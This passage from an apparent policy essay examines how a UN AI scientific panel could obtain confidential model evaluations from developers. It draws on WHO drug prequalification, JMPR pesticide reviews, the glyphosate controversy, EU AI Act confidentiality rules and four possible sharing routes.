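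The panel is also poorly prepared to receive secrets. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution imposes no duty of confidentiality. Tony Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the resolution also does not specify who should write the panel's rules of procedure. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Oweke worries that those companies could influence the panel, while a developer asked to send it evidence would worry that a competitor's employee would read the file. The UN's legal immunity stops national courts from seizing documents the UN holds, but it would also make it very hard for a developer to sue over a leak.

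### How the WHO passes on confidential reviews

The World Health Organization (WHO) has dealt with a similar problem in medicine. Its prequalification programme assesses some drugs, such as treatments for HIV and malaria. Companies send it confidential dossiers because international funders rely on its list of prequalified drugs when deciding what to buy. Many countries that need these drugs have too few reviewers to repeat the assessment, so in 2012 the WHO began passing its reports to their regulators through the collaborative registration procedure.

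A company starts the process by applying to a national regulator that has joined the scheme. It declares that the product is the same as the one the WHO assessed, and gives written consent for the WHO to share its assessment and inspection reports with that regulator. The regulator then has 30 days to agree to use the procedure for that product. Its staff have already signed confidentiality undertakings, and the WHO gives them the reports through a restricted website. The regulator aims to decide within 90 days of getting access. It can reach a different conclusion from the WHO's, but it tells the WHO what it decided.

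Dozens of regulators have joined. The company controls who sees the reports, because it consents separately for each product and country. It has a good reason to consent, since each regulator that receives the reports can let the company sell in its country sooner.

That reason does not apply if the recipient is a scientific panel. The documents used in the WHO's procedure (a consent form, a confidentiality undertaking and a declaration that the product is unchanged) are therefore a useful model for AI, but developers would need another reason to sign them.

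### Why pesticide companies send secrets to a panel

The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) also obtains company secrets without controlling any market. The WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) convene this group of experts, which advises on how much of a pesticide can safely remain on food.

A government nominates a pesticide for review, and the manufacturer commits to supplying data. The manufacturer then sends its studies, many of them unpublished, including long-term feeding experiments on animals and measurements of residues on crops. Some of the experts work out how much a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. Others estimate the highest residue that should remain if farmers use the product as directed. The JMPR publishes its conclusions and summaries of the studies, but not the studies themselves.

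Governments then negotiate limits for each crop through the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards. World trade rules treat those standards as a benchmark, and many countries adopt them directly. The manufacturer sends its data to get a limit, because without one an importing country might turn back a shipment of treated fruit, and farmers who export would avoid the pesticide.

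The JMPR also protects the data's commercial value. In its evaluations, it warns national regulators not to approve a product based on an evaluation unless the data's owner has authorised that use. A competitor therefore can't simply use the published summary to get its own version approved.

The UN's AI panel offers developers nothing comparable to market access in return for evidence. It could do so only if governments gave its findings some commercial effect, for example by shortening their own reviews of any model whose developer gave the panel access to its files. Governments could arrange this among themselves without asking the panel to judge the model. But the panel would then be helping companies reach the market, which might damage its reputation for independence.

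### What glyphosate shows about secret evidence

The JMPR's reliance on company studies became controversial over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of the WHO, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The JMPR, which is also linked to the WHO, seemed to contradict this in May 2016, when it concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

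| | IARC, 2015 | JMPR, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can glyphosate cause cancer at some level of exposure? | Is it likely to cause cancer at the levels people eat? |
| Evidence | Published research and public government documents | Published research and unpublished company studies |
| Product | Glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it | Mainly glyphosate itself |
| Answer | Probably | Unlikely |

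Much of the disagreement comes from IARC and the JMPR asking different questions, so their conclusions could both be correct. IARC identifies hazards, meaning it asks whether a substance can cause cancer, and it gave weight to studies of farm workers, who are exposed to far more glyphosate than consumers are. The JMPR estimates the risk at a particular dose. It could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but it considered those doses irrelevant to anyone's diet.

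The evidence also made a difference, most clearly on whether glyphosate damages genes. IARC found strong evidence that it does, while the JMPR found no such effect in mammals that swallowed it. A 2019 paper by Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared IARC's evidence with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which also relied heavily on company studies. About 70% of the published tests that IARC used had found damage, but only about 1% of the unpublished company tests had. The comparison does not show which set was more reliable, since journals may prefer positive results and companies have an interest in negative ones. Many of the published tests also used the full weedkiller, not glyphosate alone, so the effect of using different data is hard to separate completely from the effect of asking a different question.

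IARC did use some company evidence. Its case that glyphosate causes cancer in animals rested partly on two company experiments with mice, which it knew about from accounts published by the US agency and the JMPR. It also had a review article that tabulated tumours from 14 company studies, but decided that the article gave too little detail to evaluate them. A panel can therefore use confidential evidence without seeing the original, provided a published summary is detailed enough.

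IARC's rule against unpublished data also had a drawback, because it kept the working group from considering relevant results from a large American study of people who apply pesticides. Those results showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. Court testimony later showed that the group's chair had known of them, and the chair accepted that they would have lowered the group's estimate of the risk. The researchers' updated analysis, published in November 2017, covered more than 54,000 people and found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that had most concerned IARC.

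Critics of the JMPR objected that outsiders couldn't check its conclusion. They also pointed out that the chair of the 2016 meeting held an unpaid post at an institute that had received money from Monsanto. The European Food Safety Authority had reached a similar conclusion and refused to release the company studies it had used. Four members of the European Parliament took the authority to court, and in March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Since 2021, EU law has required the authority to publish the studies that companies submit with new applications, except passages it accepts as confidential.

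An AI panel that relied on confidential evidence could face the same distrust. If it announced that a model was unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen, independent researchers who had found otherwise would want to see the tests. The panel could limit the confusion by saying whether it was judging what a model can do at worst or what it is likely to do in ordinary use. It could also say which of its conclusions would change without the confidential evidence.

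### What Brussels and Washington allow

The AI Act permits the exchange of confidential information with foreign regulators, but this does not appear to cover a UN panel, which is not a country's regulator. A developer can agree to disclose its own trade secrets, but it cannot waive the protections that the Act's confidentiality article also gives to investigations and national security.

American policy is harder to assess because the administration has not published its review framework. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

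The best clue is the White House's reported request in September to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Kelly notes that Anthropic had declined to give the institute a model for the second time in a month. Washington reportedly dropped the request in October, which The Straits Times described as a softer stance on international safety efforts.

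Britain is a close ally with an experienced testing institute, so that concession is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a UN panel whose members include experts from China and Russia. But the September request concerned access to unreleased models, and American officials might object much less to a written account of tests on a model already on sale. If they did object, they would not need the framework to stop it, because an export control order like the one Anthropic received in June would cover most of the panel's members.

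### Four routes to a panel

#### Passing on evidence with consent

The AI Office could copy the WHO's procedure. A developer would sign a letter allowing the Office to send a particular model report to named members of the panel, who would first sign confidentiality undertakings. The developer's consent would overcome most of the AI Act's barriers to sharing the report, though the Office would still have to remove anything that could endanger security or an investigation. A developer worried about the US government would probably refuse to sign, or ask American officials first.

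Even without American pressure, developers would be more willing to consent when the results were good. The panel could end up with a flattering selection of results, as doctors did with the antidepressant trials. It would help if developers consented, before running the tests, to sharing every result of a certain kind, and if the Office disclosed who had refused.

#### Publishing summaries

The AI Office could instead publish an account of what developers had filed, as the JMPR does. It might report which tests each developer ran for biological risks, how the model scored and how long it took testers to get round the safeguards. The UN panel could use this account under its present mandate. The International AI Safety Report could also draw on it, as could anyone else. An American rule against sharing models would not stop the Office from summarising files it already held, though it might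 make developers reluctant to include much in future files.

Trade secrets are the main difficulty. Regulators often protect them by publishing totals or averages, but only a few companies build the most advanced models. If the Office published the average energy use of two models from different developers, each developer could work out the other's figure from its own. The Office could give ranges instead, but the glyphosate review article shows that a summary with too little detail may be useless to a panel.

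#### Answering the panel's questions

The AI Office could answer the UN panel's questions while keeping the evidence in-house. The panel could ask, for example, how many of the models on file had given a novice significant help with a dangerous biological task, and in how many cases an outside evaluator had confirmed the result. Officials would read the files and reply without naming companies. The panel's power to consult experts informally is probably broad enough for this, and a reply that contained no secrets would be compatible with the AI Act. The US government would also have the least reason to object to this arrangement, because no foreign expert would handle a model or a developer's documents.

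The international panel would have to take the answer on trust. It could reduce this problem by asking assessors in several countries the same question. Within the EU, members of the AI Act's scientific panel could check the answer against developers' documents if the Commission had obtained those documents for them. Publishing every question and answer, including refusals, would let outsiders see what the international panel had been unable to learn.

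The AI Office has few staff to spare for answering questions, so it could realistically take a few a year. The questions would also need to arrive early, because the panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half.

#### Making consent a condition of sale

A government could require developers to agree, before they can sell a model, to let named international bodies see part of the dossier. Every developer would then share the same part, including any bad results, and none could refuse after seeing its scores. Of the four routes, only this one gives a panel some of the leverage that a market-access condition gives a regulator.

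The EU would have to amend the AI Act before evidence given to its regulator could go to the UN panel, because the Commission cannot override the Act's confidentiality rules by adding a term of its own. The panel would also need confidentiality rules and secure storage. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel. American opposition would be the most serious obstacle, because the US could forbid sharing that the EU required.

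### Would developers file less?

The main argument against compulsory sharing is that developers would tell the regulator less if they knew others would read their disclosures. A regulator can act on a frank account of a failure. If the same account also goes to 40 experts around the world, the company's lawyers will probably edit it first, and the regulator and the panel may both learn less than the regulator would have learned without the sharing.

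In the earlier example with invented numbers, a full filing cost an extra €55 million and a poor one could bring a €600 million fine, so the developer filed in full if it thought the chance of a fine was above about 9.2%. Suppose that sharing the file with a panel adds €10 million to the expected loss from filing in full. The threshold rises to about 10.8%, and a developer that puts the chance at 10% would switch to the minimum filing.

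Developers care who sees findings about their models. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. But those negotiations were over voluntary reviews, in which the companies could set terms, so they do not show what either company would leave out of a compulsory filing.

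Experience with other products suggests that companies keep filing required studies even when others will see them. Monsanto kept submitting pesticide data after American law allowed wider disclosure, and drug companies still apply to the European Medicines Agency although it publishes their trial reports. Those companies had little choice, because regulators prescribed the studies and would have noticed if one was missing.

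The argument is much stronger for evidence that exists only because somebody chose to write it down. An engineer who expects foreign experts to read a file may not record doubts about a safeguard or describe a near miss, and no regulator would notice the omission. Kolt and colleagues' warning that disclosure may discourage rigorous testing applies here too, since a developer can avoid sharing a bad result by not running the test.

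A condition of sale could therefore allow the regulator to share only the results of prescribed tests, which a developer cannot easily omit, and keep incident narratives and internal assessments to itself. The panel could still learn from those by asking the regulator questions, such as how many incidents began during testing. Developers would still be somewhat less candid, because test reports also contain judgments that a nervous author can make vaguer. The regulator could check for this by comparing reports from before and after sharing began, and asking for full transcripts when a report had become less specific.
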